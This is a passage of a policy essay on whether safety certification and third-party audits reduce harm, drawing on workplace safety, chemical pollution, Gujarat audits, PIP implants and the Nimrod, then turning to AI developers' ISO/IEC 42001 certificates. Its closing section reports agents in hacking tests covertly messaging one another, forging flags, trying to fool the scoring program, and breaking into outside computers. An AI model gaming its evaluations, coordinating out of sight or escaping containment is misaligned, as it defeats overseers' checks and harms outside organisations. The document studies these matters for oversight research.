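The American and Spanish findings about who seeks certificates can both be true because the researchers made different comparisons. Viswanathan and colleagues compared similar workplaces. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues also compared 51 industries and found that those with more minor and serious accidents had a larger share of certified firms. About 45 percent of the Spanish building firms had certificates, compared with 29 percent of organisations in public administration and education, where accidents were much rarer. Within the building sector, certified firms had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified firms had 186. The certified builders were also larger, and larger firms tended to have fewer minor accidents per employee, so certification can't account for the whole difference.

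The American and Danish results are harder to reconcile. Dyreborg and colleagues accept that the Danish adopters may have improved while preparing for certification, which would explain part of the early gap. But two years is a long time to prepare for an audit, so selection probably explains more of it.

The Danish figures are also consistent with a moderate effect. Each has a margin of error of more than ten percentage points. A rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent gives a range from an 18 percent fall after certification to an 18 percent rise. The American estimate of 20 percent is only just outside that range and has its own margin of error.

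The Danish study may have partly compared certification with government inspection. *Interaction between OHS regulation and OHS certification in Denmark* (Hendriksen, Jørgensen and Jørgensen) reports that from 2001, certified firms were exempt from the government's initial safety inspection. In practice, certifiers took over the inspections unless someone reported an accident or a work-related illness. A 2005 revision extended the exemption to firms certified under OHSAS 18001. If the exemption still applied after 2010, certifiers that were exactly as effective as government inspectors would appear in the study to have no effect.

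The certificates may also have differed. The American data came from large certifiers that agreed to share their records, and careless certifiers have less reason to help researchers. The Danish register covered adopters throughout the country. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters* (Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 4,202 Danish workplaces and found that a certificate did not guarantee good safety management. A small group of certified workplaces had plenty of formal procedures but did little to prevent particular hazards.

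Smaller studies have had mixed results. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite research that found fewer accidents after certification at 149 Spanish firms and 37 Croatian ones, but also research that found no improvement at four Colombian companies. They also describe a study of nearly 1,000 Californian companies in which injuries fell slightly among those that adopted ISO 9001, a standard for quality rather than safety. Some of the benefit of safety certification may therefore come from working in a more orderly way, whatever the standard covers.

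OHSAS 18001 probably prevented some everyday injuries in the United States, perhaps as many as a fifth, but firms elsewhere can't count on the same result. The evidence that such systems prevent deaths and disasters is much weaker. Ghahramani and Summala cite a study of South African mines in which a well-known safety rating system did not reduce the fatality rate. They also mention a large explosion at an Esso plant that had a safety management system.

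### Responsible Care without outside checks

Injured employees can complain to their managers and claim compensation, but people who breathe a chemical plant's emissions often have no dealings with its owner. In that respect, pollution victims are more like the outsiders an AI system might harm.

The American chemical industry's trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much. Members assessed their own progress, and by the late 1990s the association had never expelled one for not meeting the codes.

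King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, using the reports of toxic chemical releases that US law requires. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size in the same line of business.

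Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, so a buyer who took membership as a sign of a clean company would have been wrong on average. Selection went the other way in the American and Danish safety studies. Members also improved no faster than non-members. In some of the calculations they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. That adjustment left them little data to compare, because few firms joined or left during the period.

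The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over those years, so a typical member could have pointed to its own falling emissions and credited Responsible Care. Only a comparison with non-members would have shown that this was a mistake.

The whole industry began to improve faster after 1990, while members kept improving at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to them. If so, comparing the two groups would understate the programme's benefit, because the gains among non-members would make members look worse. New laws or public pressure could also explain the industry's faster improvement.

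*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, dealt with selection more directly. A company joins Responsible Care as a whole, but each plant has its own emissions. In the paper's example, Dow Chemical might join because of political pressure on a plant in New Jersey. Its Louisiana plant would then become a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana, so a later change in that plant's emissions is better evidence of what membership does. The method assumes that the New Jersey engineers don't share cheaper ways of cutting pollution with their colleagues in Louisiana. For companies with only one plant, the paper used other predictors of membership, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before the programme began.

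In this version of the study, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, members' plants released roughly 20 percent more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than similar plants. After the correction for selection, the difference shrank to between 3 and 5 percent and was no longer statistically significant. For all plants together, the results ruled out a reduction of more than 2 percent but not an increase of up to 12 percent. In the version published in 2013, which included more plants, membership was estimated to have raised pollution by 15.9 percent. The two versions differ on whether the programme made pollution worse, but neither showed an average reduction.

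### What outside certification added

These results could support the case for certification, since the members had been assessing themselves. The trade association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, which allowed researchers to test what it added.

In *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They used the difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in members' emissions with the change in similar non-members' emissions. If members' emissions fell by 10 percent after 2005 and non-members' by 6 percent, for instance, the method would credit certification with a reduction of about 4 percentage points. They also corrected for the fact that companies chose whether to join. On average, they found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions.

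*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and again found no statistically significant effect of certification, this time on how often accidents happened and how severe they were.

These results give little support to the hope that an outside audit is enough to fix a weak programme. The emissions result is stronger than the accident result because plants release chemicals every year and report the amounts. The accident study may have been too small to detect even a large benefit. It had 10,315 observations, each covering one facility in one year. If 1 percent of them included an accident, there would be about 103 accidents. If these were split evenly between members and non-members, before and after 2005, each of the four groups would have about 26, so even if certification halved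 the accident rate, the result could look like chance.

Companies may also have made changes before certification became compulsory in 2005, because they knew auditors were coming. A comparison that starts in 2005 would miss part of that effect. If the certifiers mostly checked management practices, as the original codes might suggest, a plant could have passed without cutting its emissions.

King and Lenox thought self-regulation might need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". They contrasted Responsible Care with INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, which had a powerful government regulator behind it. The disappointing results after 2005 are consistent with that view, since an outsider who checks the paperwork may still lack the information or power to change how the plant operates.

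### Inspections chosen by lottery

All these studies have to estimate what certified firms would have done without a certificate. Researchers can avoid much of that difficulty when firms are selected for checks at random.

California's workplace safety regulator has randomly chosen some businesses in hazardous industries for inspection. In a 2012 study in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these inspected businesses with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have chosen but didn't. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent more at the inspected businesses, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent more. The researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses.

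The 9.4 percent is smaller than the 20 percent for OHSAS 18001 but more trustworthy, because the regulator picked workplaces for inspection at random. Companies choose when to seek a certificate, and a manager might do so in the same year as buying safer machines, which could reduce injuries even if certification had no effect.

The two figures don't show that certificates work better than inspections. Businesses chose to seek certificates, and some may have been eager to improve, while the inspected businesses had no choice. Certification also involves months of preparation and repeated audits, whereas an inspection may last only a few days. But inspectors can arrive without notice, look for physical hazards and impose fines, while certification auditors agree their dates in advance and can only withhold a certificate.

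Few studies of private audits have used random assignment. One exception is an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that randomly assigned some companies to a new system for choosing and paying their pollution auditors. Without more such experiments, the case for certification will continue to depend on comparisons between firms that wanted a certificate and firms that didn't.

### How far the results apply to AI

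Researchers could study factories because factories have many injuries and report most of them. King and Lenox did not judge companies by their major accidents because they considered these too rare to be very informative. They added that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible". AI catastrophes would be even rarer than major accidents, and there are very few frontier developers.

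The table shows roughly how much data researchers would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. It assumes equal groups of certified and uncertified organisations that differ only in certification. The frequencies for AI are illustrative.

| Harm | Assumed frequency without certification | Years of data per group to detect a 20% fall | Years of data per group to detect a halving |
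|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace injuries | 4 a year per plant | 90 | 12 |
| AI agents escaping from test systems | 2 a year per developer | 180 | 25 |
| AI catastrophes | 1 in 100 years per developer | 35,000 | 4,900 |

Ninety plants can provide 90 plant-years of data in one year. But with ten certified and ten uncertified frontier developers, it would take almost 500 years to show that certification had halved the rate of catastrophes. Governments can't wait that long, so they will have to judge certificates for the worst risks by other evidence, such as whether auditors find real faults and whether developers fix them.

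Less serious incidents would be easier to study. With the same 20 developers, researchers could detect a halving of escapes from test systems in two or three years. They would still have to show that fewer escapes mean fewer catastrophes. In the Spanish figures, certified firms had slightly fewer minor accidents than other firms but more fatal ones, although the fatal figure rests on a handful of deaths. An AI developer might likewise become very good at preventing small, familiar failures while doing nothing to prevent a rare catastrophe.

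A fair comparison would also be hard to find. The Danish study compared 805 certified workplaces with more than 12,000 uncertified ones. A frontier developer has only a few real competitors, each with different models, customers and safety staff. If the law requires audits of every large developer from the same date, as Illinois plans to do in 2028, the state will have no unaudited group for comparison.

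AI standards are also too new to have a record. The American and Danish studies appeared in 2024, 25 years after OHSAS 18001 and several years after ISO began to replace it. At that pace, the first good evidence on ISO/IEC 42001 would arrive in about 2048. Like insurers, researchers would have to cope with frequent changes to AIUC-1. A press in a metal factory may work the same way for ten years, but an AI developer could replace its model twice during a follow-up study, making it hard to tell whether the certificate or the new model caused a fall in incidents.

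The results from other industries apply best to companies that use AI agents for ordinary business. There are thousands of these companies, and their agents make frequent, countable mistakes, such as sending a customer's records to the wrong person. Many of those mistakes also hurt the company, much as workplace injuries do. A certificate that required staff to check every release might well prevent some of them, and researchers could measure how many.

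To test whether certification reduces harm from AI, researchers would need incident records from before most companies had certificates. Studies of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program, were possible because American law required every large plant to report its emissions, whether or not it belonged to the program. A legislature could require similar reports of AI incidents now, then phase in compulsory audits, using a lottery to decide which companies go first. The companies still waiting would be the comparison group that most research on certification lacks.

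## Why a certificate can be earned without lowering risk, and what corrects this

The disappointing results for Responsible Care and for Danish workplaces suggest that a firm can pass an audit without becoming any safer. It may have picked a lenient auditor, or the certificate may mainly attract firms that need to look better than they are. The inspector may never have looked at the dangerous part of the business. Staff may have written documents instead of looking for hazards. All of these problems have occurred outside AI, and researchers have tested some of the remedies.

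### When the firm chooses and pays its auditor

Suppose each of five auditors would wrongly pass an unsafe developer 10 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five fail the developer is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. A developer that can keep trying auditors until one passes it therefore has a 41 percent chance of success, even if every auditor is honest.

The table shows how this affects the certificate's value, assuming that half of all developers are unsafe and that each auditor passes a safe developer 90 percent of the time.

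| Arrangement | Safe developers that pass | Unsafe developers that pass | Unsafe share of certified developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor, whom the developer cannot replace | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Up to five tries | Almost 100% | 41% | 29% |
| Up to five tries, with auditors who wrongly pass 30% | Almost 100% | 83% | 45% |

In the last row, auditors notice that lenient colleagues get more work. Real auditors often use similar methods, so they may all catch the same fault, which would make shopping around less useful to the developer. But a developer can ask its competitors which auditor is easiest and start there. If developers had to disclose every audit they began, a buyer could at least see the four failures before the pass.

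The developer also controls access to its models. Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". This pressure can affect even evaluators that take no fee. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as lopsided because no uniform rules protect the evaluators.

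In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, AI policy researcher Keller Scholl compares the verifiers in current proposals to credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate each bundle. Scholl writes that if an agency employee thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, the bank would go to a more compliant agency. The agencies had government approval, as licensed verifiers would. But the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival, while an agency that refused to give undeserved ratings would have lost business immediately.

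Scholl also doubts that the threat of a bad reputation would deter lax verifiers enough. Arthur Andersen lost its clients after the collapse of Enron, whose accounts it had audited, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of only $745,000. Some AI buyers might also prefer a lax verifier because much of the harm would fall on others, whereas people who buy a building usually want strict fire inspections because they could lose the building.

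Scholl was answering Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813. Freedman's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* starts from a Supreme Court ruling that lets presidents dismiss the heads of independent federal agencies at will. If no agency can stay out of politics, he argues, the technical work of measuring AI systems should move as far from politics as possible. Private verifiers would measure the risks, and the government would decide what to do about them. The verifiers best at finding risks and affordable ways to reduce them would keep the work, and any that lost their independence would lose accreditation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* adds that the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard would be separate.

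Supporters also expect the scheme to create expertise that barely exists today. Freedman and Hadfield point out in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that most people who understand the safety of frontier models work for the companies that build them. Steady demand for verification would draw engineers and security researchers into independent firms. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Hadfield says she wouldn't simply pay a government laboratory to run the tests, because nobody yet knows when a model has had enough testing to count as safe, and a competitive industry would attract the investment needed to find out.

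This is a good argument for having many testers, but it leaves open who should choose among them. Competition makes verifiers more accurate only if somebody measures their accuracy and gives the accurate ones more work. If developers choose, verifiers have more reason to compete on price, speed and leniency. Scholl notes that random assignment would stop developers from shopping around, but he thinks it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. An experiment in India suggests that random assignment need not destroy that competition.

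### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, many heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

Some auditors were probably not taking the measurements, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and new approval every two years, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the cost of taking the measurements.

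In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions to the new system.

The researchers assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900, enough to cover proper measurements. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. In the second year, the fee depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

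Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise checks at plants still under the old system, including measurements of airborne particles.

| Particle readings under the old system | Auditors' reports | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below it (75 to 100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

If plants had produced such a cluster honestly, by cleaning up just enough to comply, the repeat checks would have found it too. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limits.

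The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough that it could be due to chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

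The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the cleanup was mainly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in more than 70 percent of cases. It did so in less than 10 percent of cases when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits probably reduced pollution because a regulator was ready to act on them. This fits King and Lenox's suggestion that self-regulation might need penalties from outsiders.

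Duflo and colleagues tested the changes only as a package, so the experiment can't show what random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Auditors' reported readings rose sharply when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The researchers warn that the effect might fade over time, for instance if the engineers doing the repeat checks began to collude with auditors. About 30 percent of plants filed no report in a typical year under either system, and the researchers suspect that under the old system these included the dirtiest plants.

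The experiment still offers an answer to Scholl. Auditors in the new system could not compete for clients, but in the second year they competed on accuracy, because the most accurate earned 50 percent more than the least accurate. A regulator could also assign more work to the most accurate auditors. To do this for AI, it would need something to check their answers against. Competent people can disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, but many findings in an AI audit are more like the pollution level of a waste water sample, which has a true value. These include whether a test computer can reach the internet and whether the developer ran a test it had promised.

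### When weak firms want the label most

Even an honest certifier can't control who applies. Suppose a privacy seal for websites costs $1,000 a year. A famous shop might gain only $500 in sales from it, because customers already trust the shop. An unknown site that secretly installs advertising software might gain $5,000. If the certifier doesn't check for such software, only the unknown site has a reason to buy the seal.

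TRUSTe, which began certifying websites' privacy practices in the 1990s, became the best-known example of this problem. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman, an economist then at Harvard, compared certified and uncertified sites using data from SiteAdvisor. The company's software visited sites, downloaded their programs and gave each site a different email address to see which ones led to spam. In data from 2006, 5.4 percent of TRUSTe's certified sites were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5 percent of other sites, so visitors had reason to be more careful with a site that carried the seal.

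The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, which might be more likely both to seek a seal and to cause trouble. His result shows a selection effect and doesn't mean that the seal made any site worse. Similarly, the chemical companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be the heavier polluters. Edelman's tests looked for spam and unwanted software, while the seal mainly concerned whether a site had a privacy policy and followed it, but few visitors would have drawn that distinction when they saw a badge with "trust" in its name.

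The remedy is to make the certificate harder to get for the firms that deserve it least. If the site in the example had to give up $10,000 of income from its hidden software to pass, it would no longer apply. The seal might then be worth more to honest sites, because customers would have a reason to believe it. Edelman found that sites with a competing seal from the Better Business Bureau, which had stricter entry requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average. This fits the theory, though the two seals may have attracted different kinds of business for other reasons.

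A strict entry test also has to be repeated. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of failing to conduct its promised annual review in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle.

When audits are compulsory, as they will be for large developers in Illinois, weak firms can't be the main applicants because everyone must take part. But making audits compulsory doesn't make them any better. The Gujarat scheme was compulsory, and the regulator still received false reports from many plants and none from others.

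### When the inspector does not examine the hazard

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. European law required an approved body to assess how the company made them, and PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. PIP claimed in its paperwork to use medical-grade silicone, but for years it filled many of the implants with a cheaper industrial gel.

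According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and November 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. PIP's staff could therefore hide the industrial gel before the auditors arrived and show them the correct documents.

French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptured implants. A British review later found that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands.

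A German woman who had received the implants sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. That seems plausible. If a factory sells 100,000 implants a year and each contains 300 grams of gel, it needs 30 tonnes of gel a year. An auditor who finds invoices for only 10 tonnes of the approved gel knows something is wrong without opening any implants.

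TÜV Rheinland replied that it had followed the rules and that PIP had deceived it too. The Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or inspect business records, though they had to act on any evidence that a product might break the rules. French courts disagreed about the certifier's liability, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found it negligent. The auditors may have done everything a routine audit normally included, which would make the case more worrying for other kinds of certificate.

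The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires certifiers to make at least one unannounced visit to such manufacturers every five years and to test samples of the product. This addresses the trick PIP used, although a company that cheats for only one year in five has a good chance of avoiding the surprise visit. The rule's effect on patients will be hard to measure because the EU introduced it everywhere, leaving no comparison group.

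An AI auditor could make the same mistake by reading a test report for one version of a model without checking which version customers are using. To check this simply, the auditor could calculate a digital fingerprint of the model's files during the test and compare it with the fingerprint of the version in use, since any change to the files would change the fingerprint. Auditors could also look at records that the safety team didn't write, such as bills for computing power, to see whether a test that supposedly ran for a week really did.

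Even an auditor who checked everything in the scope would miss some hazards. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to groups of agents. A certificate for one agent may therefore be weak evidence of what happens when hundreds of them work together.

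### When documents replace the search for hazards

People at PIP lied, but a firm can also fail when everyone involved believes it is safe. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described decoupling, in which organisations adopt the procedures that outsiders expect but keep them separate from the actual work, which goes on unchanged. This may explain why the Danish workplaces with plenty of safety procedures did little about particular hazards.

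A certificate is most likely to be earned without lowering risk where the main product of safety work is a document. A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by test results and other evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and aviation, offshore oil and several AI developers have since adopted it. When people write a safety case only to confirm what they already believe, engineers call the result "paper safety".

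The best-known example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe inside the aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had rated a fire of this kind as improbable in a safety case it completed less than two years earlier.

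Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, led an independent review for the government, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The work became a matter of completing paperwork. BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, yet gave its customer, the Ministry of Defence, the impression that it had finished. QinetiQ, hired as independent adviser, approved the work without properly reading the reports.

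The Nimrod project had a hazard list, a written argument and an outside reviewer, and the documents gave people a reason to stop worrying. Nobody had to falsify anything for this to happen. A safety case starts from the claim that the system is safe, so the people writing it can easily end up collecting evidence for that claim instead of looking for evidence against it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has criticised safety cases for this reason, and Feakins and colleagues report a similar objection from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

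Defenders of safety cases can also cite Haddon-Cave, who concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the 14 deaths. The danger came from the combination of a refuelling system added in 1982 and a hot pipe close to places where fuel could collect. Testing the pipe and the fuel system separately might not have revealed it, but an engineer who had to explain in writing why fuel could never reach the pipe would have had to inspect the area around it.

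Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case works only if developers begin it before the system exists. Developers should list the hazards, remove those they can, reduce the others, name a person who accepts the remaining risk, and keep updating the case until the system goes out of service. The paper compares this to an aircraft engine, which is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, with testing as only one step. It criticises most safety cases for frontier AI for concentrating on the decision to release a finished model. Such a case may show that testers found nothing wrong without showing that developers removed or reduced the hazards during design.

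Suppose a developer claims that agents under test cannot reach outside systems. A weak safety case would cite the rule that test computers must be isolated and attach a clean test result. A better one would identify ways the claim could be false, such as a contractor connecting a test computer to the internet by mistake. Freedman and Hadfield report that this happened in tests of Anthropic's models. The developer could then add an alarm for any outside connection, assign one person to respond to it, and test the alarm by deliberately opening a connection.

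An auditor can test for decoupling by choosing a few hazards from the developer's list and asking what anyone changed because of them. If staff can't name a single design change, delayed release or new control, the list probably has little influence on their work. The auditor should also count the hazards that are still open, a check that would have quickly exposed the problem with the Nimrod.

No experiment like the one in Gujarat has tested safety cases. Haddon-Cave's conclusion is an expert's judgement about one accident, and the industries that use safety cases also have strong regulators and experienced engineers. A certifier needs fixed criteria to decide who passes, but Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into hard standards, because the argument has to change with the system. A certifier could reasonably require a developer to have a safety case and check that staff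 use it, but a template for the contents would encourage people to just fill in the blanks.

### Applying the remedies to AI

Very few of these remedies have been tested on AI developers. The table shows evidence from other fields separately from the situation in AI at the end of 2026.

| Remedy | Evidence from other fields | Position for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Tested in Gujarat, as part of a package | Proposed |
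| Assigned auditors | Tested in Gujarat, as part of a package | Developers still choose |
| Deep access | Common in nuclear inspection, but not tested separately | Voluntary trials |
| Unannounced retests | Tested in Gujarat, as part of a package; required for some medical devices | Possible for public products, harder for internal models |
| Published adverse findings | Good evidence from American workplace safety | Required in Illinois from 2028, with redactions |
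| Suspension after incidents | No controlled test | Proposed and then dropped in California |

Developers could easily afford a pooled fund. If six of them each paid in $5 million a year, they would raise $30 million annually. AVERI, the nonprofit that promotes frontier AI audits, was trying to raise only $13 million to pay for 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors included AIUC, which sells AI certificates and insurance, and employees of leading AI companies. These donations show how hard it is to find money outside the industry, though they don't show that AVERI is biased. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pay into the pool together. Someone other than the developers would have to control the fund, or the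 developers could cut its budget after a critical report.

Pooled money has little effect if the developer can still reject an auditor it dislikes, so the same body should assign the auditors. Only a few organisations can assess frontier models, and each needs months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need this kind of time at the start. A fixed three-year term that the developer could neither shorten nor renew would give the auditor time to learn without making it depend on the developer for further work. Neither the Illinois law nor the federal draft would do this, because both let developers hire their own auditors.

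In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to admit several groups of evaluators and give each the same access as the company's own safety staff. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI's agreements with its embedded assessors fall short of this, although they let assessors see source code and training data. Auditors seem to need deep access to find hidden faults. But PIP's certifier was allowed to make surprise visits and never did, so the rules should also specify what auditors must examine.

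Unannounced retests are straightforward for a product on sale, because a tester can open an ordinary customer account and repeat some of the certification tests without the developer knowing. For internal models, an outside team would need permanent access so that it could choose when to test. The model might still recognise the test, but the developer's staff could not prepare for it.

A second team should also repeat some of each auditor's work. In Gujarat, if an auditor falsified ten readings, there was an 89 percent chance that the engineers would recheck at least one. For AI audits, rechecking a random fifth of the findings in every audit would be a stronger deterrent than rechecking one audit in five, because an auditor might do only one a year. This would be easier if evaluators shared their results so that others could judge the quality, as Siegel-Singh suggests.

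A study by Matthew Johnson, who also worked on the American study of OHSAS 18001, supports publishing bad results. In 2009 the federal workplace safety regulator began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a certain amount. Johnson compared the effects of cases just above and just below that amount, and found that each press release improved safety compliance at other workplaces nearby as much as 210 extra inspections would have. However, the press releases reported a government inspector's findings, which employers could not redact. In Illinois the developer itself will publish the audit report, so the law's effect will depend partly on how much the developer removes.

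Suspending a certificate after an incident would tie it more closely to actual harm, but it could also encourage developers to hide incidents. Freedman and Hadfield stress that the public learned of the break-ins of 2026 largely because the companies chose to disclose them. Suppose a developer would lose its certificate for a month if it reported an incident, and a hidden incident has a 20 percent chance of coming to light. The suspension for hiding one would then have to last more than five months for reporting to be the better choice. A sensible rule would trigger an immediate outside review of every reported incident and suspend the certificate only if the developer had concealed something or failed to fix the cause. According to Hadfield, the federal draft also includes a stronger measure, which would let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block the release of a model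 that a verifier found too dangerous.

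## What the record of AI developers shows so far

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they are certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI work. In 2026, models from both companies broke into other organisations' computers during tests. How much these break-ins count against certification depends on what the certificates covered and what would have happened without them.

### Certificates the developers held

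The big cloud companies were the first to be certified. In November 2024, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a certificate for four AI services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to several developers' models. Google Cloud followed a month later, according to its head of risk and compliance (Manfra, 2024). Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page now lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app as certified. Microsoft has a certificate for the models it offers through Azure AI Foundry and for its Security Copilot.

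Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January. Schellman, an audit firm that also works with AIUC-1, issued it. Anthropic said the certificate gave "independent validation" that the company had a comprehensive framework for finding and reducing risks from its AI systems. Anthropic lists it among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the service through which other companies' software uses its models.

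The date of OpenAI's certificate is harder to establish. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* says that the company maintains an ISO/IEC 42001 management system for its "consumer and business AI products and models", and displays a badge with the word "Certified". It gives no date and doesn't name the certifier. The page already had the same wording in June 2026. Two small websites that track vendors' credentials narrow the date further. EFROS's *OpenAI ChatGPT* (2026) listed no such certificate in May, and StackPosture's *OpenAI* (2026) listed one on 10 June. If both are right, OpenAI got its certificate no more than about ten weeks before its agents attacked another company. But neither website is strong evidence, and the introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* still listed only security and privacy certificates in November.

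| Company | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | What it covers, according to the company |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Announced November 2024 | Bedrock and three other AI services |
| Google | Announced December 2024 | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Anthropic | Announced January 2025 | Listed for commercial products |
| OpenAI | Probably May or June 2026 | Consumer and business products and models |
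| Microsoft | By August 2026 | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot |

CEPA, a Washington research institute, published a commentary in August 2026 that called the standard "AI's first global trust mark" but warned that it does not guarantee accurate answers or protection from misuse.

OpenAI also has older credentials. Its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, for information security, covers ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and its service for software developers. Its latest SOC 2 report covers the year to 30 June 2026.

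### How the agents got out

On 8 July 2026, eight days after that year ended, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to capture a "flag", a secret code that proves success. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another.

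*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how some agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other in the internal store from which all the agents could fetch software. These were mostly agents that OpenAI had accidentally given impossible tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to generate any flag, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they began looking for a way to fool the program.

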